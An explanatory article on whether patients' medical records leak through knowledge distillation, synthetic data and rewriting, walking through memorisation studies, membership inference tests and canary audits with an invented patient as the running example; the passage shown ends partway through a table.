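# Whether personal data survives distillation and synthetic data generation

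## How a person's record can reach a model that never saw it

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to obtain a small, cheap model that does nearly as well as a large one. Synthetic data generation also starts with a model trained on real records, but uses it to produce a dataset of new records that resemble the real ones. The organisation that holds the real records then publishes the synthetic ones or trains on them.

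Distillation and synthetic data generation both put a step between people's records and what reaches the public, and several published privacy defences rely on that step. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe the reasoning as data minimisation, in which a student model that receives only the teacher's predictions takes in less private information and so should retain less. Some researchers hold that the extra step protects people, while others find that it leaves certain individuals exposed. Others accept only differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by no more than a set bound.

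### From the record to the release

Ines Varga is an invented patient, aged 41. Her doctor's note gives her name, the date of her visit and a positive HIV test. Her hospital trains a language model, the teacher, on this note and thousands of others. Training adjusts the teacher's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns the notes a higher probability. Varga's note changes the parameters slightly, and passages from it may do so many times, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) identifies this copying as a risk because language models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

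The hospital then runs the teacher on a set of prompts and stores the outputs. It can train a student on them and release the student, or it can publish the outputs as a synthetic dataset. Nobody outside the hospital receives the note or the teacher.

A teacher model can memorize personal data that it could then pass on. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system. The models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that United States law protects. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 further cases of possibly sensitive content, such as diagnoses and family relationships. These models could serve as teachers, but the study did not distill them into student models.

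### Soft and hard distillation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In soft distillation the student learns to match all of those probabilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use the standard loss, which at each position is

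soft loss = T² × Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Both models divide their logits by the temperature, T, before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher has three possible tokens to choose from, with logits of 6, 3 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 2 they are 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, which gives the student much more information about the teacher's second and third choices.

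Hard distillation drops the probabilities. The teacher writes text, and the student trains on that text as it would on any other:

hard loss = −Σ log p(next token in the teacher's text, given the tokens before it)

Borkar and colleagues gave their teacher the first 50 tokens of each training example, had it generate another 206, and trained a student on the results. A developer who can access the teacher only through a service that returns text also has to train the student on generated text. That text doesn't include the 17.5% probability of a word the teacher rejected. But if the teacher reproduces a sentence from Varga's note, the student trains on that sentence just as if it had come from the hospital's files. A synthetic dataset poses the same risk because it also consists of model-generated text.

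Many variants lie between these two. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for language models, which differ in the divergence they minimise and in the source of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every position.

### What the student reads

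The teacher needs inputs to respond to, and their origin matters to Varga as much as the loss function does.

Zhang and colleagues split 11,000 instruction-and-answer examples into halves and checked that the halves shared no duplicates. They trained the teacher model on one half and used the other to distill it into a student. Any information the student has about the teacher's half must therefore have come through the teacher.

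The inputs used to prompt the teacher may overlap with the private records. A hospital that prompts its teacher with published case reports could include one about Varga without noticing. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They removed 5,275 duplicates, then put the near-duplicates back. The teacher's photographs became easier to identify as training data when the student's inputs included a near-copy. Overlap can also be partial. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) study on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a reference answer that the student does not. In their example, the teacher sees confidential clinical annotations. The student reads only the case description, but the annotations shape every probability it learns to match.

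The inputs may also be the private records themselves. Borkar and colleagues trained their teacher on a million passages of web text and distilled on the same million. Developers do this for compression or better performance. In such a set-up, the student is trained on Varga's note, and distillation changes only the target it learns from. A finding that this student copies little is therefore evidence about the training objective. It doesn't show what reaches a student that never had the notes.

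### Four things that might survive

Verbatim text is the most familiar route. Ronaghi and colleagues trained a model on 378,035 notes from American family practices, then prompted it with details that a billing clerk might know: a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice. In 95.9% of cases, the generated note contained text copied from that patient's records. But 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings or a stock line recording no chest pain, so an exact match with Varga's note may reveal nothing about her.

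A generated note that puts Varga on antiretroviral drugs discloses her HIV status even if it repeats no phrase from her record. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this kind of disclosure separately. Because a model can guess some diagnoses from age and sex, they compared patients in the training data with matched patients outside it. Given the same routine details, the model ranked a patient with the diagnosis above a patient without it 91% of the time for abortion and 82% for HIV. Given only public demographics, it did no better than chance.

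A student model can also acquire facts that were missing from its own training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained small teacher networks on points with random labels, so that a correct answer could come only from memory. They distilled on 60% of the points and tested the student on the remaining 40%. With three possible labels, a student that learned from plain labels scored about 30%, and one that learned from the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%. In other settings the student recovered every withheld label. Soft labels carry information about the teacher's whole function, so a student that reproduces enough of that function also reproduces the teacher's fit to the memorised points. The effect depends strongly on temperature. In a related experiment with a small transformer, it was clear at a temperature of 10, but at 0.1 the student's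 performance no longer depended on the teacher. The networks were tiny and the student had many labels to learn from, so the result shows that this kind of leakage is possible but does not estimate how often it would occur with hospital notes.

A membership signal is any trace that lets someone judge whether a record was a member of the teacher's training set. It is weaker than a fact. The person looking may already have the whole note and learn only that the hospital used it. That can still do harm, as Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) acknowledge in an otherwise sceptical review, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. If every patient in the training set has HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis.

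The last route is a diffuse shift, a change in the statistics of many outputs that no single output shows. Work on subliminal learning demonstrates this most clearly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instructed a teacher model that its favourite colour was emerald, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The lists contained nothing a reader could object to, yet when asked for its favourite colour, the student often gave a higher probability to emerald or to a related colour such as green. In 75.3% of the study's evaluations, however, some other trait gained more than the one the teacher had.

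This is only an analogy for Varga's case, because the instruction about emerald was present for every number the teacher wrote, whereas her note is one among thousands. Zhao and Zhong describe the effect as brittle and tested it only on students that started from the same model as the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent under that condition, although broad sets of prompts can carry a trait between different models.

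### How testers look for traces

Extraction tests check for verbatim text. Borkar and colleagues give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and let it choose the most probable token at each step. They count the passage as memorised only if the next 50 tokens match exactly. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to distillation, counting memorisation as inherited when both teacher and student complete the passage. These tests miss paraphrases and measure only what someone could extract if they already had the beginning of the passage.

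Membership inference tests for a weaker signal, which is whether a given record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the tester a record from the training set or a fresh one. The tester can query the model and must say which kind of record it is. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the record, since training lowers the loss on records in the training set. Stronger methods use shadow models, which the tester trains with and without the record to see how a model behaves in each case. The likelihood ratio attack, for example, uses them to estimate which case better explains the behavior of the model under test.

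Testers can also insert an artificial record, called a canary, in the training data and search for its traces later. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) include each canary with a probability of one half, usually in several copies, and test how well two kinds of attacker can tell whether it was included. One attacker can query the model trained on the records and read its probabilities. The other has only the synthetic dataset. This second attacker can check how closely the nearest synthetic records resemble the canary, or fit a simple word-sequence model to the synthetic text and see how probable the canary is under that model. A successful attack of either kind proves that at least that much information leaks, but a failed attack may just have been a poor one.

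Most tests give each record a score, and the tester labels every record above some threshold a member. The true positive rate is the share of members labelled as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members labelled as members. The AUC, short for area under the curve and also written AUROC, summarises the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

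Average measures such as accuracy and AUC can hide a serious privacy risk to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. It would seriously harm the users it identifies, but its AUC is barely above 0.5 and its accuracy is 50.05%, the same as that of a useless attack with a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Averages can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. On an image classifier, their simple loss test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

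How much an accusation is worth also depends on how rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues use the formula

precision = p × TPR / ( p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR )

where p is the share of members among the people under test, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a test that finds 75% of members and wrongly accuses 1% of non-members. If one person in ten is a member, 89% of its accusations are correct. If one in a hundred is, the figure falls to 43%. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95% before they count an attack as reliable, on the ground that anything less leaves the person room for plausible denial.

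### What the student can hold at most

When the student's inputs are public, everything it contains about the private notes has passed from the notes to the teacher, from the teacher to its outputs, and from the outputs to the student. Each stage can lose information about Varga, and none can add any. This is the data processing inequality:

I(records; student) ≤ I(records; teacher)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Jagielski and colleagues note that the best possible attack on the student can therefore do no better than the best possible attack on the teacher. This limit no longer holds if the student receives some of the private records directly, because information about them can then reach it without passing through the teacher.

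The inequality limits the best possible test, but the test someone actually uses may be weaker. Jagielski and colleagues ran one attack on students and another on the teacher's answers from which those students had learned. The attack on the students did better, though a student cannot contain more information about the teacher's records than the answers did. They attribute this to training, which interpolates between the answers and so makes the information easier to find. Lu and colleagues found a large gap between two tests on the same fifteen students from on-policy distillation. The ordinary loss test had an AUC between 0.502 and 0.559, close to guessing. Their own test had a mean AUC of 0.875. It has the student write fresh text for each record and compares the student's probabilities, token by token, with those of models trained without that record. A low score on one test is therefore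 poor evidence that the information is gone.

### One record in a thousand

A small calculation shows how a trace that is undetectable in any single output can become obvious across many. Suppose the teacher stores only the mean of n = 1,000 patients' blood test readings. When prompted, it outputs random values centred on that mean, with standard deviation s. Varga's reading lies 3s above the mean of the other 999. The attacker knows those 999 readings and wants to know whether the stored mean includes hers.

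Her reading raises the stored mean by 3s/n, or 0.003s. One emitted value varies by s, over 300 times as much, and reveals practically nothing. But the attacker can average m values, and the average varies by only s/√m. Dividing the shift by that variation gives the separation between the two cases:

separation = (3s / n) ÷ (s / √m) = 3√m / n

The attacker's best rule is to guess "included" if the average lies above the midpoint between the two possible means. The rule is right with probability Φ(separation / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

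| Emitted values (m) | Separation | Correct guesses | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 50.1% | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 52% | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 68% | 0.75 | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 75% |

A student that trains on the million values and stores their average keeps all of this trace. It still holds less information than the teacher, whose stored mean would settle the question. Deleting suspicious outputs would not help Varga, because none of the million values is suspicious.

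This attack relies heavily on knowing the other patients' readings. If the attacker knows only the general distribution of readings, also with standard deviation s, the mean of 1,000 unknown readings is uncertain by about s/√n, and no number of emitted values removes that uncertainty. The separation therefore cannot exceed 3/√n, or 0.095, and the attacker's accuracy stays at about 52% however large the release.

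More measurements per person make each person easier to detect. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculate how much a published set of means reveals about one record to an attacker who knows the population's distribution but not the dataset's other members. To get the separation, they take the record's distance from the population mean on each attribute in standard deviations, square these distances, add them up, divide by the number of records, and take the square root. Unusual people are therefore easier to detect, and everyone is harder to detect in a larger dataset. In their simulation with 1,000 records and 5,000 attributes, a typical record has a separation of about 2.2, which corresponds to 87% correct guesses. Researchers first developed attacks of this kind on genetic data, where each person contributes thousands of measurements.

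Training a neural network resembles computing a table of means, because each step moves the parameters by the average of the corrections calculated from a batch of records. Azize and Basu use this resemblance to suggest that the best canaries are the records whose corrections lie furthest from the rest.

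## The case that distillation and rewriting protect individuals

European and British law already requires data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes in its guidance, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of European regulators, has applied this principle to AI. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) asks regulators to check whether a developer could reach the same goal less intrusively. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, advise developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. Developers who have already collected personal data could replace some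 or all of it with synthetic data where feasible.

The argument for distillation applies the same principle to the model that an organisation releases. The hospital wants the student to learn general patterns, such as which drugs go with which diagnoses. These patterns appear in thousands of notes and affect thousands of the teacher's answers, while the date of Varga's visit appears only in her notes. Supporters therefore expect the student to learn the general patterns and miss most individual details.

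### Early defences

*Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2019) was the first paper to propose distillation as a complete defence against membership inference. In its method, an organisation first trains a teacher model on the private records without any protection. It then uses the teacher to label a second set of records, which resemble the private ones but include none of them. Finally, it trains a student model on the second set and the teacher's probabilities, and releases only the student. The student is as large as the teacher because the aim is privacy rather than compression.

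For the second set, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prefer records on which the teacher's answer has low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability falls on one label. If the teacher is almost certain about a case, removing any one patient from its training data would hardly change the answer, so the answer reveals little about that patient. To test this, they sorted shopping records by entropy, divided them into batches of 10,000 and trained a student on each batch. Students trained on higher-entropy batches were more accurate but also easier to attack.

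One experiment used Texas hospital records to train a model that predicted each patient's treatment. An attacker who could read the parameters of an undefended model correctly identified whether a record was in the training data 84.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker was right 55.3% of the time against the distilled student. Distillation reduced accuracy on new patients from 48.7% to 48.6%. In five other combinations of dataset and model, it reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points, and the same attack was right at most 55.7% of the time.

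In one comparison, differentially private training gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and privacy than distillation. On a set of small photographs, it produced a model with 52.2% accuracy, while a distilled student reached 65.0% at about the same attack success rate. Results like this explain much of the appeal of distillation. A hospital may reject a formal privacy guarantee if the model is too inaccurate to use.

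The method requires a second set of similar records, which a hospital may not have. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr showed that a generator trained on the private photographs could supply artificial ones instead, but the student's accuracy then fell from 65.0% to at most 57.5%. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) describes SELENA, a system that needs no second set. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the private data, so that each record is left out of the training data for ten of the models. It labels each record with the average of those ten models' predictions. A final model then trains on all the private records with these labels. It would therefore train on Varga's record, but with a label produced by models that had not trained on it.

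Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries the 25-model system once about a record can do no better than guess. The final model largely keeps this protection if its training is stable enough that small changes in the data have little effect on the model. The proof does not cover attackers who send several related queries, and the protection can fail when similar records have different labels. In tests on the Texas data, SELENA lowered the best attack's accuracy from 66.0% to 55.1% with no loss in the model's own accuracy. On a harder set of photographs, attack accuracy fell from 74.8% to 58.3%, and the model lost 2.4 points of its own accuracy.

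*Repeated Knowledge Distillation with Confidence Masking to Mitigate Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes a variant in which each student becomes the teacher of the next, and the developer distorts the confidence scores at every round. The developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy by adjusting the number of rounds and the amount of distortion. With a 0.6% loss in test accuracy, the method made an attack on the model's outputs completely ineffective, even when the transfer data and the private records came from different sources. An attack that read the parameters became much less accurate but still had some success.

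All these results are average accuracies, which can hide a serious risk to a few people. An attack that was always right about 10.6% of people and guessed at random about the rest would also score 55.3%. Jagielski and colleagues later attacked distilled models with stronger methods and concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy.

### How much a student copies

An attacker has to infer membership from a classifier's labels, but a language model can disclose a record outright in the text it outputs. Borkar and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that distillation reduces such disclosure.

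The researchers compared three models from the Pythia family. The teacher had 12 billion parameters and the student 1.4 billion. The third model, the baseline, was the same size as the student but learned from the text in the ordinary way, with a comparable computing budget. Small models memorise less than large ones, so without the baseline, a gap between teacher and student might reflect only their difference in size. All three models trained on one million passages of 256 tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers then applied their extraction test, which requires an exact match of 50 tokens, to every passage.

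The teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student also reproduced less than the baseline when the models were trained on other texts, and in two other model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3.

| Models and training text | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
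| Pythia, synthetic web text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

A passage fails this test if even one token differs, so Borkar and colleagues also counted near matches. They found 502 for the student and 1,104 for the baseline. When they lengthened both the prompt and the required match to 100 tokens, the student reproduced 316 passages and the baseline 630. Distillation roughly halved copying on each of these measures.

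The student also predicted text better than the baseline. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The Pythia student scored 17.31, the baseline 17.69 and the teacher 15.66, so distillation closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the teacher. In OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 it closed about 78%. A developer who wants a small model would have reason to distil it even without any interest in privacy.

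To test whether the student copies passages because the teacher memorised them, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student from soft distillation reproduced 18 of them (0.9%), and a student from hard distillation reproduced 50 (2.6%). Both students had an overall memorisation rate of 0.07%, which does not reflect this difference in what they inherited from the teacher. Most of the hard student's extra passages were ones that a model of its size would not ordinarily have memorised.

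The count of 18 is also the lowest in the study. Passages memorised by the teacher but not the baseline made up 13% of what the OLMo-2 student memorised and 27% for the Qwen-3 student. For Qwen-3, that is roughly 700 passages in a million. This is a small fraction of the 34,500 or so that its teacher had memorised, but it is still a large number if each passage is somebody's medical note.

### Why a student might copy less

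Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction in memorisation to the training target. In ordinary training, the target assigns a probability of 100% to the actual next token at each position. A small model that cannot predict that token from the context still lowers its loss by raising the token's probability, and after enough repetitions it reproduces the passage. They call this forced memorisation. In soft distillation, a student that cannot match the teacher's probabilities may learn a flatter distribution, in which no single token dominates.

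To check this account, they took 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline had both memorised but the student had not. For each model, they measured the probability it gave to the true text and the entropy of its predictions. The teacher gave the true text a high probability and had low entropy, so it was confident throughout. The baseline also gave the text a high probability, but its entropy was much higher. The student had high entropy and gave the text a low probability.

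This pattern is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The teacher assigned a probability close to 100% to the true token in these passages, so the two training targets may not have differed much. Temperature probably accounts for part of the effect, since training used a temperature of 2 and higher temperatures reduced memorisation further.

Hard distillation must work differently, because its student trains with the ordinary loss and still copies as little. A likely reason is that the teacher changes the text. It writes everything after the first 50 tokens of each passage and reproduces the original continuation exactly in only 0.33% of cases, so the student never sees most of the others in their original form. The student does train on the original first 50 tokens of every passage, but the test cannot detect whether it memorised them, because they serve as the prompt.

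### Which passages survive, and removing them first

A student is more likely to copy some passages than others. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia student memorised, the teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676. Borkar and colleagues call these passages easy to memorise. The passages compress well with zlib, a standard compression program, which usually means they contain repetition or predictable wording. Duplication doesn't explain why they were memorised, since the researchers report that FineWeb contains no duplicate sequences.

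If this holds for hospital notes, it would help protect Varga, because stock phrases and section headings would survive distillation more often than an unusual sentence about her. But compressibility does not fully determine which passages a model memorises. The Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models all tended to memorise compressible text, yet the sets of passages they memorised did not overlap. A hospital could not tell from a note's wording alone whether a given model would reproduce it.

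A developer can use the teacher to predict well which passages will be memorised. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two measurements, the compressed size of a passage and the teacher's perplexity on it. In a test sample with three ordinary passages for every memorised one, the classifier flagged every memorised passage, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised. It therefore wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the ordinary passages. At that rate, it would flag some 2,000 ordinary passages in a million, along with the 706 memorised ones. A developer who dropped every flagged passage would lose less than 0.3% of the training text.

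The researchers next removed the 706 memorised passages from the distillation data and trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorised only 4 passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher had trained on the 706 passages and had memorised most of them. If the count of four covers the removed passages as well as the remaining ones, the new student learned none of the 706 from the teacher's answers on other text, at least in a form that this test could detect.

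A hospital that wanted to copy this procedure would have to distil one student privately, test it, remove the passages it had memorised and distil again. The first student is needed because the classifier was trained on passages that an earlier student had already memorised, and the removal experiment used the actual list of those passages, not the classifier's predictions. Distilling twice is practical for a small model, and it lets the hospital reduce copying before it releases anything.

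The study's main limit is that the soft student trained on the same passages as the teacher. The results therefore measure how much distillation reduced memorisation, not whether it keeps text from a student that has never seen it. For a hospital that would otherwise train a small model on its notes, the results are a strong reason to distil. A student that never receives the notes should copy even less, since it has fewer ways to learn the text, but the figure of 18 passages out of 1,955 is not an estimate of how many would reach that student.

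### Rewriting records before training

A hospital can also change the records themselves. The simplest way is identifier scrubbing, in which software replaces names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details with placeholders. In rewriting, a language model that has not trained on the hospital's records reads them one at a time and writes a synthetic version of each. The hospital then trains on the synthetic versions.

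Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, compared these methods under the same conditions. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records, so that no model could have seen them before, and added 100 canaries. Each canary copied its medical history from one of the artificial patients, but had a new identity and one extra drug with an invented name, such as Mabsartinib. They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and put 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 copies of each canary into the training data, depending on its group. They trained two target models on this data, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger gpt-oss-20b. If a target model could name the invented drug, it must have learned it from the canary.

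The clearest measure is the probability that the target model, given a canary's record up to the invented drug, writes the drug's name next. After direct training, Qwen3.5-4B's probability was 16% for a canary it had seen once and 99% for one it had seen 64 times. The other target model needed more repetition, with a probability of about one in 37,000 after one copy and 69% after 64.

Scrubbing did little to prevent this. Qwen3.5-4B still produced the drug 7% of the time after one copy and 94% after 64. The scrubbing software removed the patient's name, address and social security number, but left the drug because it is not an identifier. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, it also left the date of birth. Scrubbing does keep the name out of the training data, but it cannot protect a patient from someone who already has most of the record and wants to learn the rest.

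Goldfish, which changes the training rather than the records, did somewhat better. It excludes about a quarter of the tokens from the loss, so the model gets no direct training to predict them. It skips the same tokens in every copy of a record, so repetition does not fill the gaps. On Qwen3.5-4B the probability levelled off at 30% to 40%, well below the 99% for direct training but still far too high for a medical record.

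Rewriting had a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues' plain instruction asked for a paraphrase that kept every medical fact. Their privacy-aware instruction asked the rewriting model to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and to leave common clinical information unchanged. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the plain instruction lowered the probability of the invented drug to between one in a billion and one in a thousand. With the privacy-aware instruction, the typical canary was no more likely to leak than if the target model had never trained on the records.

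A second test ranks the true drug name against 6,300 other invented names. The table shows the number of canaries, out of 100, for which the true name ranked first. A true name would almost never rank first by chance.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 86 | 73 |
| Identifier scrubbing | 87 | 68 |
| Goldfish | 53 | 37 |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 7 |
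| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12 | 4 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24 | 6 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Differentially private training | 0 | 0 |

The target models trained on privacy-aware rewrites predicted new patient records almost as well as models trained directly on the originals. Differentially private training reduced performance considerably more than rewriting did. Zhao and colleagues judge privacy-aware rewriting to have the best overall balance between privacy and performance of the methods compared.

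Some of the apparent benefit of plain rewriting may come from how the tests work. A paraphrase that keeps every medical fact also keeps the invented drug, and usually the patient's name. But both tests prompt the target model with the original record, and the model was trained on a differently worded version. It may have stored the drug but fail to produce it because the prompt is worded differently. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as which drug beginning with M a named patient was taking. The two kinds of test agreed well overall but much less among the methods that leaked most, so a hospital should run both.

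The privacy-aware instruction changes what the target model can learn. One canary described a 29-year-old woman named Lenora Daugherty. GPT-5.5's version renamed her Melissa Hart, made her 42, gave her a new address and social security number, and left out the invented drug. Her heart bypass became a different heart procedure, but her miscarriage, obesity and pneumonia stayed. If Varga's note went through the same process, her HIV diagnosis might survive under a false name, and a reader who did not recognise the rest of her history would learn nothing about her from it.

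Fictional replacements can make the records medically wrong. In another example from the study, the patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay, and the rewriting model replaces the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer drug. The smaller rewriting model changed one patient's miscarriage to an ectopic pregnancy. Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness by how well a target model predicts unseen records, which may not reveal a false association between tooth decay and a cancer drug. When they had a language model grade the rewrites, the sets with higher quality grades tended to produce worse target models. But its privacy grades closely tracked the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so a hospital could use them to screen a set of rewrites before training on it.

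The choice of rewriting model also raises a data minimisation problem. Stronger models generally protected the canaries better, and GPT-5.5, which runs on its developer's servers, gave the best results. To use it, a hospital would have to send Varga's full note to another company. The hospital could run Qwen3.5-4B on its own machines, but the privacy-aware method then left 24 canaries ranked first on one target model, compared with 5 when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting.

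Even the best rewriting does not guarantee protection, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The rewriting model has to identify rare details from a single record, and it can miss one. Repetition increases the risk. If the model missed a drug in one copy out of a hundred, the drug would have a 1% chance of reaching the training data for a patient whose record appeared once, and a 47% chance for a patient with 64 separately rewritten copies. Such misses may explain the few leaks that remained. Among the 20 canaries that appeared 16 times, Qwen3.5-4B produced one patient's drug in about one attempt in 200, while the probability for the next most exposed patient was one in a hundred billion.

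## The case that some individuals stay exposed

The leaks that remained after rewriting affected very few patients, so an average over all patients makes the method look safe. Researchers who doubt that distillation is a sufficient defence argue that a hospital owes privacy to each individual patient, and that protecting the others does not help a patient whose medication was revealed.

### Why a lower average is not enough

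Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make this argument with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It reveals whether one particular person is in the training data, and nothing about anyone else. If that person is Varga, one of 10,000 patients in the data, the defence exposes 0.01% of them, so it would pass any test that measures the share of members an attacker can find. Adding records from another 10,000 patients halves the share, but Varga is as exposed as before. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate has the same weakness, because it is also a share of all members.

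Aerni and colleagues then measured how far individual records depart from the average in practice. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members overall, but it detected the membership of the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, including a boat on land and people labelled as a truck.

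Medical data can show the same gap. Moritz Knolle, a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich, led an audit of models trained on seven clinical datasets. According to Nature Asia, the audit focused on each patient's risk. Knolle gave the reason in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*: "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." A later paper, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), reports that the attack succeeded almost perfectly on some of those patients.

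None of these researchers denies that exposing fewer people is worthwhile, but they dispute the claim that a low average risk shows a release is safe for everyone in it. Knolle and colleagues note that the remaining risk falls disproportionately on groups that are underrepresented in the training data, so a hospital that accepts a small average risk may be placing most of it on its unusual patients.

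### The likelihood ratio attack

To measure one record's exposure, a tester has to compare the model's loss on that record with the loss expected from a model that never trained on it. Any competent model predicts some records easily, so a low loss alone doesn't show that a record is exposed. Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack to make this comparison separately for each record.

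Suppose the hospital's model predicts a diagnosis from the rest of a patient's record. An attacker who already has Varga's full record would proceed as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar records, half of them with Varga's record and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for p, the probability it assigns to her true diagnosis, and convert p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.
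3. Fit a Gaussian, the standard bell curve, to the log-odds from each group. This takes only a mean and a variance per group.
4. Ask the hospital's model for its own log-odds on her record and calculate the score below.
5. Call her a member if the score exceeds a threshold that keeps false accusations rare.

score = height of the "with" curve at the observed log-odds ÷ height of the "without" curve at the same point

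If the two curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test of that single number can find more members at the same false positive rate.

Suppose Varga's record is unusual. Shadow models trained on it have mean log-odds of 4, a probability of about 98%, and those trained without it have a mean of 0, or 50%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives her diagnosis a probability of 95%, or log-odds of 2.94. The score is about 44, which is strong evidence that she was in the training data. Another patient has a routine record, with means of 5.0 for models trained on it and 4.8 for the others. The hospital's model gives that patient's diagnosis a probability of 99.3%, but the score is only 1.01. A simple loss test would have ranked the routine patient as more likely to be a member.

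Carlini and colleagues' attack identified 8.4% of training-set members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple loss test identified practically none. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had evaluated their distilled students with a test much like the simple one, so their low attack rates don't show how well the students would resist a stronger attack.

### Testing students record by record

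Jagielski and colleagues adapted the likelihood ratio attack to distillation and measured its success on each record. In their main experiments, the student never saw the teacher's private training data and learned from the teacher's soft labels on a separate set of inputs.

| Dataset | Content | Teacher records | Student inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 30,000 | 14,725 |
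| Purchase-100 | Shopping records | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Texas-100 | Hospital records | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia text | 500,000 | The remaining records |

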